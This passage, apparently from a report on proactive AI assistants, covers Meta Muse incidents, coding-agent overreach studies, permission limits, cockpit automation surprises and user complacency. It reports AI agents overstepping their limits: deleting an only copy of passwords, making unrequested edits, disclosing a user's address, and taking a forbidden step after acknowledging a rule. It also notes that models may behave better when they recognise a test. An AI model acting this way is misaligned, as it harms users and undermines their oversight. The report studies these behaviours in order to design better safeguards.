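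Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. This may be technically true of the notifications if a user accepted that permission at set-up. But few people who let an app see notifications expect it to read their encrypted messages and comment on them. The permission, in effect, specified what the app could access and do, but not for what purpose. A permission record also limits only the access that is checked against it. For example, Maria might disconnect her email in one menu while her assistant can still read the same messages on her screen.

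Other employees received messages about childcare requests they had never made and orders they had never placed. One user, who had only discussed fishing weather and tides, got balances for two bank accounts and feared that they were someone else's. Roberts said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the information was real or invented. Real balances would be a serious disclosure of another customer's data, while invented ones would be factual errors, which no permission rule could prevent.

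The posts are weak evidence of how common such problems are. Many came from a group where employees report faults, and people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by then. Сизов (2026) reports in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* that Meta also told TechCrunch its employees have access to different versions of Muse from the public's. This difference doesn't rule out the Signal case, because people outside Meta reproduced the access. Apple changed its operating system in the same week to give users more control over what agents do with their data, after a columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

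### How often coding agents overstep

Incidents like these don't show how often overreach happens, because nobody knows how many sales Muse handled without trouble. Researchers have counted such cases among coding agents, whose actions are easier to log and to compare with what the user asked for.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which an ordinary request could lead an agent to do too much. In one, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products the researchers tested deleted the password file.

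They ran about 7,500 trials with those products and six underlying models. A run counted as overeager if the agent, acting outside the authorised scope, changed something or read a sensitive location, such as a key store. Every task could be completed without doing so. The researchers also simulated a cautious, a moderate and an aggressive agent, and kept only scenarios that the cautious one handled better than the aggressive one. The results therefore show how agents behave in scenarios that invite overreach, and the rates in everyday work are probably lower.

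The most useful finding came from a flaw the researchers noticed in their first design, in which each request stated what the user had authorised. Claude Code never overstepped in that version. When they removed the statement and left everything else the same, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs. If the statement had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 4,000 experiments. Removing the statement also raised the rate for every model they compared across products, by 12 to 17 percentage points.

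Qu and colleagues conclude that a test that spells out what an agent may do measures whether the agent can match its actions to written limits, not whether it can work out those limits itself. This helps designers, because matching actions to written limits is easier and apparently works. Maria never writes a request for an unrequested action, so she has no natural place to state its limits. The product could instead show the model the relevant entries in her permission record each time it evaluates a possible action. Nobody tested this with proactive assistants, but it would take little effort to try.

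The product around the model mattered more than the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which tend to keep going, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across the products. OpenHands may have overstepped less partly because it did less work overall. The researchers scored overreach separately from whether the agent finished, so leaving a task unfinished didn't worsen its overreach score. Within one product, changing the model still moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points.

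### When a question is taken as an instruction

The agents in those scenarios at least had a task that called for changes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested a situation closer to Maria's, in which the user requests no changes.

They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one off partway through. A second model continued the conversation as the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. In the main test, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a program was slow, so any edit was unrequested. A judge model could not reliably tell the continuations from the real sessions, and none of the tested models stated outright that it was in a test. This matters because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

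| Model | Sessions with unrequested edits |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 of 100 |

When a user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a change would be, the model replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change. Another user asked Kimi K3 for a better way to handle software builds. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was a question but that "it might be inviting a solution". It then edited a file, treating its belief about what the user would welcome as permission.

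The counts depend on how one defines a change. A human checked ten of the transcripts and agreed with the judge model on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the human did not think worth counting. Lim and Neo kept these cases because their rule covered any edit. Excluding such edits would have left only a little over half of the flagged sessions, though ten transcripts are too few for a precise figure. The judge and the simulated user both ran on a DeepSeek model, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

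The other two scenarios tested whether an agent that did have a task would get around an obstacle without authorisation. Agents did so in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100 in one scenario and in 87 to 94 in the other. The second range is high partly because the agents could have mistaken the obstacle for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated that scenario with a written rule forbidding the step. Two of the models then never took the step, but Kimi K3 still took it in 13 sessions, in at least one of them after acknowledging the rule.

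Together with the results of Qu and colleagues, this suggests that designers should state the limits to the model and also enforce them with a separate program. A written limit prevents most overreach with almost no effort, but the model may misinterpret or disregard it, so the program has to stop the remaining cases.

### What each limit would have done for Robb

Designers have several such limits to choose from, and they would have worked very differently on the Saturday of the keyboard sale.

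| Limit | Effect on the keyboard sale | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only background work | Muse reports that someone has asked about the keyboard | Finished work |
| Drafts | A reply waits until Robb sends it | Speed, and some of the saved effort |
| Spending cap | None | Very little |
| Tiers by reversibility | Depends on whether the gate looks at what a message contains | Some harmless actions now need approval |
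| Fresh consent for disclosures and commitments | Muse asks before it gives out the address or agrees a time | An immediate answer at those points |

In OpenAI's television example, the dot does only read-only work until the user approves the refund request. This limit prevents any wrong change to the outside world and still lets the assistant find things the user would have missed. The limit doesn't protect privacy, as the Signal reminder shows. A researcher quoted by Sataua points out that a user who withdraws access can't take back what the agent has already seen. Turning off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT also doesn't automatically delete information the dot received earlier. An expiry date on read access therefore needs a matching rule for deleting what the assistant has stored.

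Drafts work well for Maria's reply to Dana, which can wait until the evening. They work less well for Marketplace messages, because a buyer who gets no answer for three hours may buy another keyboard. Drafts also protect users only if users read them before pressing send, which becomes less certain as the drafts get better.

A spending cap is easy to enforce because a program only has to compare two numbers. It should limit total spending over a period as well as single purchases, since a limit of $50 per purchase still allows twenty purchases of $40. But a cap protects only against financial losses. No sensible cap would have stopped Muse from giving out Robb's address, because Robb was selling, not buying, and the keyboard was worth only $15.

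Reversibility tiers sort actions by how hard they are to undo. Maria's assistant might add a private note to her calendar without asking, send a teammate an invitation and report it, and ask before permanently deleting a file. @Scale (2026), a conference for engineers who run large computer systems, published an account of how Meta does something similar for agents working on its own infrastructure. A language model examines each operation an agent could use and assigns it a risk score and a risk category, such as read-only or data deletion. Agents can then ask permission before the riskiest operations.

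A gate that checks only the operation works poorly when the same operation can be harmless or harmful. The agents in the tidying scenario could delete the rubbish and the only copy of the passwords with the same command. Muse used the same kind of message to tell Usman that the keyboard was available and to say where Robb lived. Strictly speaking, nobody can unsend either message, so the gate would have to stop both or neither. If it stopped both, Robb would gain little from having Muse answer his messages. The gate has to check what the operation acts on, and sometimes when, because the same command can become irreversible after a certain time.

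Fresh consent fits Robb's case best. The assistant keeps its standing permission for routine replies but asks again before it shares private information or makes a commitment on the user's behalf. Suppose ten people write about the keyboard and exchange forty messages with Muse. If Robb had to approve every message, he would see forty prompts. If Muse asked only before giving out the address and agreeing on a time, he might see one, in which Muse gives Usman's offer, says he wants to come tonight between eight and ten, and asks whether it may send him the address. Robb would have known that he was going out and could have turned down that time.

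The disadvantage is that much of what people want from an assistant involves making commitments. If Maria has to confirm every meeting, her assistant becomes a drafting tool. She can avoid most of this by naming people, such as her four teammates, with whom it may make commitments without asking her. For urgent matters, the assistant also needs a safe reply to give while it waits, for example that the seller will confirm a time later.

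The gate must also recognise disclosures and commitments, which models can't always be relied on to do. In HALO, Claude Opus 5.5 added a name and a location to a message that the records restricted to two words. Private data is easier to catch, because a simple program can search every outgoing message for the user's address, phone number or bank details without relying on the model's judgment. A promise such as "see you at eight" contains nothing to search for, so a second model has to read the message before it goes out, and it will sometimes miss one.

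## Making unrequested actions noticeable: lessons from airline cockpits

Even a good gate will let some wrong actions through, and others will fall within a permission the user did give, as the keyboard sale apparently did. The user then has to notice them. Airlines have long dealt with this problem, because an airliner's automation often changes what it is doing without a command from the pilots. In simulator studies, pilots have missed these changes, and accident investigators have reconstructed what can happen when they do.

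### Modes, and changes nobody commanded

A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it behaves, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. In one mode an autopilot holds the aircraft's altitude, and in another it descends at a rate the pilots have chosen. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes.

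*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, describes how an automatic mode change can surprise a pilot. A controller tells the crew to climb, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. As the aircraft gets close, the system switches to a mode for levelling off. The controller then changes the instruction to a lower altitude. The pilot turns the same dial, but the aircraft keeps climbing because the dial has no effect in the new mode.

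The current modes appear as short labels along the top of the primary flight display, which also shows speed, altitude and the position of the nose. For example, "MCP SPD" means the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, is holding the speed the pilots selected. On Boeing aircraft, a green box briefly surrounds a label that has just changed.

Pilots choose many modes themselves, but the system can also switch modes by itself because of earlier inputs, its own logic or a sensor reading. This is called an indirect mode change. Rosenkrans quotes a Boeing 737 captain who was turning towards an assigned heading in December 2007 when the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake. The autopilot left the mode that follows the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller corrected them.

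Maria's assistant has modes too. It can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Suppose it asks her about meetings until it is confident enough to book them itself. On Friday it asks about a call with a supplier. Over the weekend it processes more of her email and its confidence passes the threshold, so on Monday it books a meeting with Dana without asking. It now sends an invitation in response to a polite email that it would have asked her about last week. This is an indirect mode change, because Maria didn't change any settings, and few products would announce it.

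### How a surprise develops

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system, a core part of cockpit automation, and tested in a simulator how well pilots understood it. One of their papers takes its title from the question "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" They later asked pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has a great deal of autonomy and authority, how it had surprised them and how they monitored it.

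Woods and Sarter (1998) draw this work together in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. In their account, an automation surprise starts well before the crew notices it, when what they believe the system is set up to do begins to differ from its actual setup. Nothing looks wrong as long as both would produce the same flight path. The crew asks what the aircraft is doing once it departs from the path they expected, for example by flying past the point where it should have begun its descent.

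Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- Its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

An assistant that takes unrequested actions meets the first condition by definition. Most of its users will meet the second, since nobody trains them. Feedback is therefore the condition designers can do the most about.

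Crews generally discovered the gap from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays, and by then there may be too little time to recover. Like a crew that misses a change on the display, Maria may overlook the new block in her calendar and find out what the assistant did only when Dana is in the lobby on Thursday.

### Announced, displayed and still missed

Pilots can miss a mode change even when the display shows it. Boeing's researchers found that 30% to 40% of mode changes went undetected even though the display highlighted them with the green box. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 flight simulator experiment in which researchers triggered changes of vertical mode that pilots hadn't commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

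In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the labels showing which automation mode was active. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was in force, and they often missed automatic mode changes. In other cases, they didn't think through what a label meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

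Mumaw and Billman cite that study in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* to support the point that looking at an indication may not make someone aware of it. They add that people can also know things they never looked at. A record that Maria opened a notification is therefore weak evidence that she became aware of what the assistant had done.

Understanding a change can be harder than seeing it. Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events, including the aircraft that kept climbing, and asked what had caused them. Each of the 178 usable questionnaires covered three of the five events.

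| Event | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the line to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot enters a lower altitude | 49% |
| The aircraft won't turn just after take-off | 48% |
| The aircraft ignores a change of runway | 29% |
| The aircraft misses an altitude limit during a programmed descent | 21% |

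Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training explained who did well. Performance depended more on what the automation was doing. Most pilots could work out the first event because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot the line for the same reason as the autopilot. The last two events depended on computer calculations that pilots can't see. The pilots would probably have done worse in the air, since they answered the questionnaire without having to fly an aircraft.

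If the pattern holds for assistants, Maria will easily understand a booking that a human assistant would have made for the same reason, but will struggle to understand one based on a combination of her reading speed, her past replies and a gap in her calendar.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the approach almost second by second.

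The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one was faulty and read −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air. It also marked this reading as valid, so the autothrottle kept using it instead of switching to the right-hand one. The active autopilot took its height from the right-hand altimeter, which worked.

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare" and cuts the engines to idle. It does so when the radio height is below 27 feet, the wing flaps are far enough out, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is not holding or moving to a selected altitude. At 2,000 feet, the crew selected a mode for descending at a fixed rate. This ended the altitude hold, and because the radio height read −8 feet, all the conditions were now met. The label on both pilots' displays changed to "RETARD"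 when it should have been "MCP SPD", and the engines went to idle.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | "RETARD" appears at about 2,000 feet and thrust drops to idle |
| 10:24:36 | The safety pilot, who is there to observe, mentions a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agrees |
| 10:24:46 | The aircraft reaches the correct descent path at about 1,300 feet |
| 10:25:23 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet |
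| 10:25:47 | The control columns shake at 460 feet to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose their lift |
| 10:25:56 | The crew pushes the thrust levers fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | The flight recording ends |

The mode label "RETARD" was on the displays for at least 84 seconds before the stall warning. For roughly the first 60 of those, it was the crew's only indication that the autothrottle would no longer hold their speed. Neither the voice recording nor the flight data shows that anyone noticed it. The airline's own manual told pilots to call out mode changes, but the recording contains no such calls, and the Board found that some of the airline's 737 pilots only checked the labels silently.

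At first, the wrong mode produced idle thrust, which a pilot would have expected because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above its descent path and it had to lose both height and speed. Idle thrust only began to look wrong once the aircraft had joined the path and needed power again. By then the crew was running the landing checklist late, and the captain was teaching as well as supervising the first officer, who was at the controls and still in training.

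The crew also had other warnings. A landing gear alarm sounded several times during the descent, guidance bars vanished from the captain's display, and an amber light came on when the crew armed the speed brakes. The Board traced nearly all of these warnings to the altimeter, and the crew did identify the altimeter as faulty. But no manual for pilots explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right-hand autopilot was flying, so the crew had no way to know what the failure would cause.

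When the stall warning came, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took over, and the autothrottle, still in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle within about a second. Recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet, and the aircraft had 400 to 450. But simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved the flight. The crew therefore still had time to reverse the autothrottle's action when they noticed it, but only seconds.

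### Was it the pilots or the design?

The Board concluded that the faulty altimeter made the autothrottle reduce thrust too early, and that the crew failed to monitor speed and to carry out the recovery correctly. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) describes this as mainly blaming the pilots. It cites a New York Times report that comments from American parties, including Boeing and the aviation regulator, led the Board to leave out most of a study it had commissioned from Sidney Dekker, a specialist in human error. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) has a chapter on the crash titled "TK1951: An automation surprise".

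The Board's report still describes the approach as an automation surprise that no Boeing 737 manual or training course would have explained. The Board accepted that the crew could not have been expected to work out what the altimeter warnings meant, but held that they should have seen the speed falling. Both findings can be true, and a designer gains little from choosing between them. None of the three qualified people in front of the displays reacted to the label, so a product that depends on an untrained person reacting to a similar label will often fail.

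In 2004 Boeing's safety board discussed two flights on which the same landing mode had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided this was not a safety problem, partly because it assumed that pilots received adequate warnings to step in. The Dutch Safety Board thought an extra warning would have been worthwhile and recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed alarm.

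Boeing also heard about few of these faults. Two similar incidents had occurred shortly before the crash, but the crews hadn't reported them because the fault didn't recur on the flight home and couldn't be reproduced on the ground. At other airlines, too, recorded flight data showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. The New York Times, in an article carried by NZ Herald, compared the crash with the two later Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a single failed sensor again triggered the automation and pilots again lacked information that could have helped them.

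### Most surprises end harmlessly

Accidents such as flight 1951 give a misleading idea of the usual outcome. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports a survey of 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly through the Dutch pilots' association. The pilots answered questions about the last time they had asked something like "What is it doing now?"

Pilots in the survey each experienced about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases, the aircraft never entered an undesired state. The other 10% amounts to about one event per pilot every three years that would be worth reporting. Only one surprise (0.5%) led to aircraft damage.

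De Boer and Dekker also asked who had discovered the surprise. The pilot answering the survey had done so in 89% of cases, an alerting system in 7% and the other pilot in 5%. The survey could only count surprises that somebody had discovered, so a mode change that nobody noticed, and that did no harm, isn't in the data. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often pilots notice changes, and it can't be compared with Boeing's finding that they miss 30% to 40% of highlighted changes. The participants were also volunteers relying on memory, and those with a good story may have been keener to answer.

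Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63% of surprises. Because aircraft systems rarely break, De Boer and Dekker take this to mean mostly that pilots misunderstood a system that was working. They may be right, but they didn't test this in the survey, and their interpretation supports the model they favour, which attributes surprises to complex systems rather than careless people. On flight 1951 the equipment was faulty. In either case, the pilots couldn't tell whether the system had failed or they had misunderstood it, and Maria won't be able to tell a bug from a bad inference unless the assistant gives its reason.

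Users may not become more watchful after a surprise. In the survey, 59% said the event hadn't changed their trust in the automation.

### How far the comparison holds

An assistant's user is worse placed than a pilot to notice an unrequested action in almost every respect. Pilots are trained, on duty and facing the display, while Maria may be asleep, in a meeting or on holiday. A pilot can also compare the speed indicator with the speed the crew selected, but Maria made no request that she could compare with the booking. On flight 1951, the wrong mode appeared just after the crew pressed a button, so they had some reason to look at the label. A user who has requested nothing has no similar reason to check what the assistant has done.

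Errors in flight also show up eventually, because the aircraft ends up at the wrong height or speed, but a wrongly archived email may never be noticed. And assistants have to compete for attention with every other app on the phone, whereas cockpit designers control nearly everything on the display.

The comparison is too pessimistic in other ways. Flight 1951's crew had 84 seconds between the first indication and the stall warning, whereas Maria has from Monday evening until sometime on Wednesday, when Dana might buy a train ticket. Most wrong bookings can be cancelled, and they are almost never fatal. An assistant can also explain its action in a full sentence and repeat the explanation the next day, while a cockpit label has room for only a few letters.

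The extra time helps only if something prompts Maria to look before it runs out. If she first learns of the meeting on Thursday, the two days she had to catch the error helped her no more than 84 seconds helped the crew. Some errors also take effect as quickly as those in a cockpit. For example, once an assistant has sent someone her address, she has no time left to catch the mistake.

The cockpit research therefore probably overestimates both how often users of proactive assistants will notice a displayed change and how much damage follows when they don't. Its figures don't carry over to these assistants. Nobody has shown that their users miss 30% or 40% of notices, and the true share could easily be higher.

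### Before or after the action

An announcement before the action gives the user a chance to prevent it. In its guidance on autopilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a similar warning, which engineers call "bark before bite". When the autopilot is struggling, for example because ice is building up on the wings, an alert should come early enough for the pilot to take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself.

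The equivalent for Maria is a message that the assistant will invite Dana at six o'clock unless she stops it. Its value depends on whether she sees it by then. Suppose she looks at her phone at random moments, on average once every two hours. The chance that she has looked within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/2)

which comes to 22% after half an hour, 63% after two hours and 95% after six. A short delay would therefore look considerate in a product demonstration and protect her only about one time in five. Dana's email could easily wait six hours. Overnight the formula fails altogether, because Maria doesn't look at all, so the delay should count only hours when she is normally awake.

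Since silence isn't consent, a countdown is suitable only as an extra protection for actions that Maria has already permitted.

An assistant can act first and notify the user afterwards when an action is urgent, such as freezing a bank card, or small and easy to reverse. The notice should stay visible until the user has dealt with it. The FAA suggests that an important mode change in a cockpit might flash for about ten seconds, but this assumes that someone is in front of the screen.

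### What the notice should contain

Mauro and colleagues propose that pilots need to understand four things about every mode: what the automation controls, which data it uses, what target it is pursuing, and what it will do once it reaches that target or fails to. They meant this list as a guide to training, but it also works well as a template for an assistant's notices, because the assistant can supply the answers each time instead of relying on users to remember them.

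| Question | Autothrottle on flight 1951 | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What is it controlling? | Engine thrust | Her calendar, and an invitation in her name |
| Which data is it using? | Left altimeter: −8 feet | Dana's email of Monday, and a free hour on Thursday |
| What is it trying to achieve? | Idle thrust for touchdown | A meeting about the contract before the end of the month |
| What will it do next? | Keep thrust at idle until the aircraft has landed | Offer Friday if Dana declines |

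The error is visible in the second row. "RETARD" was an accurate label for a mode that every 737 pilot sees at the end of a normal landing, whereas "Landing thrust: height −8 feet" would have been absurd at 2,000 feet. The crew were very busy, and no one has tested whether they would have noticed it, but the display would at least have contained the contradiction.

For Maria, "Meeting with Dana booked" is the equivalent of "RETARD". A better notice would read, "Invited Dana for Thursday at 2, because her email on Monday suggested catching up about the contract. I assumed you wanted to meet." The last sentence states the assumption, so if Maria wanted her lawyer to see the contract first, she can spot the wrong assumption as well as the unwanted meeting.

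The notice must give the assistant's actual reason for acting. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any action afterwards, so the notice should link to the email that triggered the booking and the permission entry that allowed it, both recorded when the assistant acted.

Boeing has explored cockpit labels that describe what the aircraft will do instead of naming its mode. Rosenkrans describes a new design with labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", a line that previews the effect of a target before the pilot commits to it, and seven modes in total. Assistants could do the same. Maria could predict what her assistant will do from the label "Books meetings with your team without asking", but not from "Proactive mode: balanced". The assistant should also notify her before it starts doing something new without asking, even if each later booking doesn't need a notice.

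### Which actions deserve an interruption

If every action produced the same notice, Maria would soon swipe them all away. (The next section discusses how attention declines when an assistant is usually right.) Woods and Sarter also warn that badly designed automation makes its greatest demands when people are busiest, which is when they can least afford another message. A designer therefore has to rank notices, and a rough value for each is

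chance that the action is wrong × extra harm if nobody catches it × how much the notice raises the chance of catching it

With the invented figures used earlier, a wrong booking causes Maria 10 units of trouble if she catches it in time and 200 if she doesn't. Suppose 10% of bookings are wrong and a prominent notice raises the share of errors she catches from 40% to 90%. The notice then saves her an average of 0.1 × 190 × 0.5 = 9.5 units per booking, far more than the 0.5 units it takes to read. If a misfiled newsletter causes her 1 unit of trouble, the same calculation gives 0.05 units, so the notice isn't worth sending by itself and can go in a daily summary.

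The first term is dangerous if it comes from the model's own confidence. An assistant that is 99.9% sure about Dana would value the notice at under 0.1 units and keep quiet, so users would be least likely to notice its most overconfident mistakes. The term should come from the measured error rate for that kind of action. Fixed rules are safer still, such as always giving a separate notice for any action that spends money, contacts someone new, discloses personal details or turns something down.

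An industry safety group that Rosenkrans cites wanted, at a minimum, an alert whenever the selected mode conflicts with the aircraft's speed and height. This check works without identifying which reading is wrong. An assistant could likewise compare each action with the other information it has. For example, it could raise the priority of the notice if it has arranged a visit for an evening when the user's calendar has them elsewhere.

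### Where the user already looks

Pilots watched speed and altitude much more than mode labels, so it makes sense to show notice of a change next to what changed. Maria looks at her calendar, her conversation with Dana and her lock screen, not at an activity page three menus into the assistant's settings. The Thursday block should include a note that the assistant created it and why, and the thread with Dana should show which message Maria didn't write.

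A prominent position alone isn't enough to get a change noticed. The crew missed "RETARD" even though it appeared at the top of the display that pilots use most. Visual emphasis alone isn't enough either, since pilots missed many changes despite the green box.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used AI agents several times a day. They wanted any help offered during an agent's run to stay in the background, and they objected to pop-ups that demanded a response. The cockpit studies suggest that people overlook background information even when it matters. But these interviewees were waiting for work they had requested, so they already had a reason to look at the screen. For actions nobody requested, a background display is suitable for low-ranked notices, but the top-ranked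 ones have to interrupt, even if users would rather they didn't.

### Why a complete activity log can still fail the user

The flight recorder on flight 1951 stored about 1,100 measurements covering the last 25 hours of flying. It was an excellent log, and enough of it survived for investigators to establish when the autothrottle changed mode and what readings it was using, but it did not help the crew.

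An auditor and a user need different things from a record. An auditor reads it after something has gone wrong, knows roughly what to look for and has weeks to find it. The auditor needs the record to be complete and accurate. Maria doesn't know that anything has happened, so she needs a reason to look, and then she needs to find the one wrong action quickly. Woods and Sarter write that after accidents of this kind, reviewers typically ask why nobody put the information together when all of it was available. A company with a complete log could just as unfairly ask its users why they missed an action that the log recorded.

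A complete log can make the user's task harder. One model in HALO ran an average of 17 commands before correctly deciding not to act. At 200 such decisions a day, the log would gain 3,400 entries for commands that led to no action. The invitation to Dana would be one more line among them, probably recorded as a successful calendar operation.

People who try to follow agents through raw records report similar trouble. Ten of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed often watched their agent work, hoping to catch errors. This occasionally worked, as when one person saw an agent searching the wrong folder, but mostly they couldn't understand the record. One person without a technical background said, "I don't know what it's doing," and simply trusted it.

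Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the main conversation that picks out decisions from the agent's run that the agent made without being told to. Sixteen people used an agent to build a web application and generate a video, with and without the panel. With the panel, they noticed choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. Using the panel also took more mental effort, partly because some suggestions were about things too far ahead. The study was small and covered requested work, but it suggests that pointing out the agent's assumptions helps people more than showing them every step.

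A proactive assistant still needs the complete log, because Maria will want to check it when something surprises her. She should be able to search it by what changed in her life, such as people contacted, money spent, appointments moved and messages hidden. The commands behind each change should be there for anyone who needs them. Each entry should also show what triggered the change, what the assistant inferred she wanted, which permission it used and her deadline for objecting. A program with fixed rules can then build her daily summary from the log, so that no change is left out because the model classified it as routine.

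## Checking an assistant that is usually right

A good notice gets Maria to look at a booking, but she still has to check whether it was right. After fifty good bookings in a row, she will probably glance at the fifty-first and move on. Psychologists have studied this decline in attention for decades in people who supervise automated systems, and researchers now find a similar decline in people who supervise coding agents.

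### Why people miss errors

Suppose the assistant gets one booking in ten wrong and Maria has stopped opening its daily summary. This is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants.

She may instead read the notice, see that Dana wanted to meet, and never reread Dana's email. Relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself is called automation bias. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error).

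Maria can also miss the booking while looking carefully for it. If she reads 60 entries and 59 are fine, she may overlook the one that is wrong, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone.

These failures need different remedies. A reminder may help a user who has stopped looking. A user who trusts the notice too much needs to see the original email beside the notice. A user who reads everything needs a shorter list. A team that knows only that users missed an error can't tell which remedy to choose.

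### Steady automation and inattentive people

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

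After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. Maria is closer to the first case, because she delegates her diary so she can do something else. The first result is also awkward for product teams, because they work hard to make an assistant behave the same way every day.

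Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments to study the effects of automating more of a task. Johnson (2025) describes the result as a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people with a poorer understanding of the situation and less able to recover when the automation fails. An assistant that books meetings automates more of the task than one that drafts invitations, so its users can expect more benefit in routine use and more trouble when it fails.

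Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple systems. The direction of the trade-off is therefore a better guide for an assistant's designer than the size measured in the laboratory.

Experiencing failures can make people check more. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced alarms that failed to sound, while the others were only told this could happen. The first group monitored the alarms better and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully and made just as many commission errors.

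In a related experiment, also with 24 people, participants who experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly. The people who followed wrong advice tended to have checked the least.

So people seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed them. If Maria catches her assistant inviting the wrong person, she may check the names on later invitations but not whether she wanted the meetings. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes resembles the training in which people heard about failures without experiencing them, so designers shouldn't expect it to help much.

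### When checking less is sensible

An operator can miss an error without being complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, even if they divide their attention perfectly. In Moray and Inagaki's view, operators are complacent only if they check the automated system less often than an optimal observer would.

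The cost figures used earlier for Maria's bookings show how much difference this makes. A wrong booking causes her 10 units of trouble if she catches it and 200 if she doesn't. Suppose a careful check takes 1 unit of effort and catches 90% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if

error rate × 0.9 × 190 > 1

so the threshold is an error rate of about 0.6%. Now suppose the assistant improves and its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%.

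| Per 1,000 bookings | 2% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bookings | 20 | 5 |
| Maria's best policy | Check them all | Check none |
| Errors she misses | 2 | 5 |
| Her total burden, including checks | 1,580 | 1,000 |

Maria is better off with the improved assistant and is right to stop checking it, even though more than twice as many errors now go uncorrected. A team that measured only uncorrected errors would wrongly conclude that its users had become careless.

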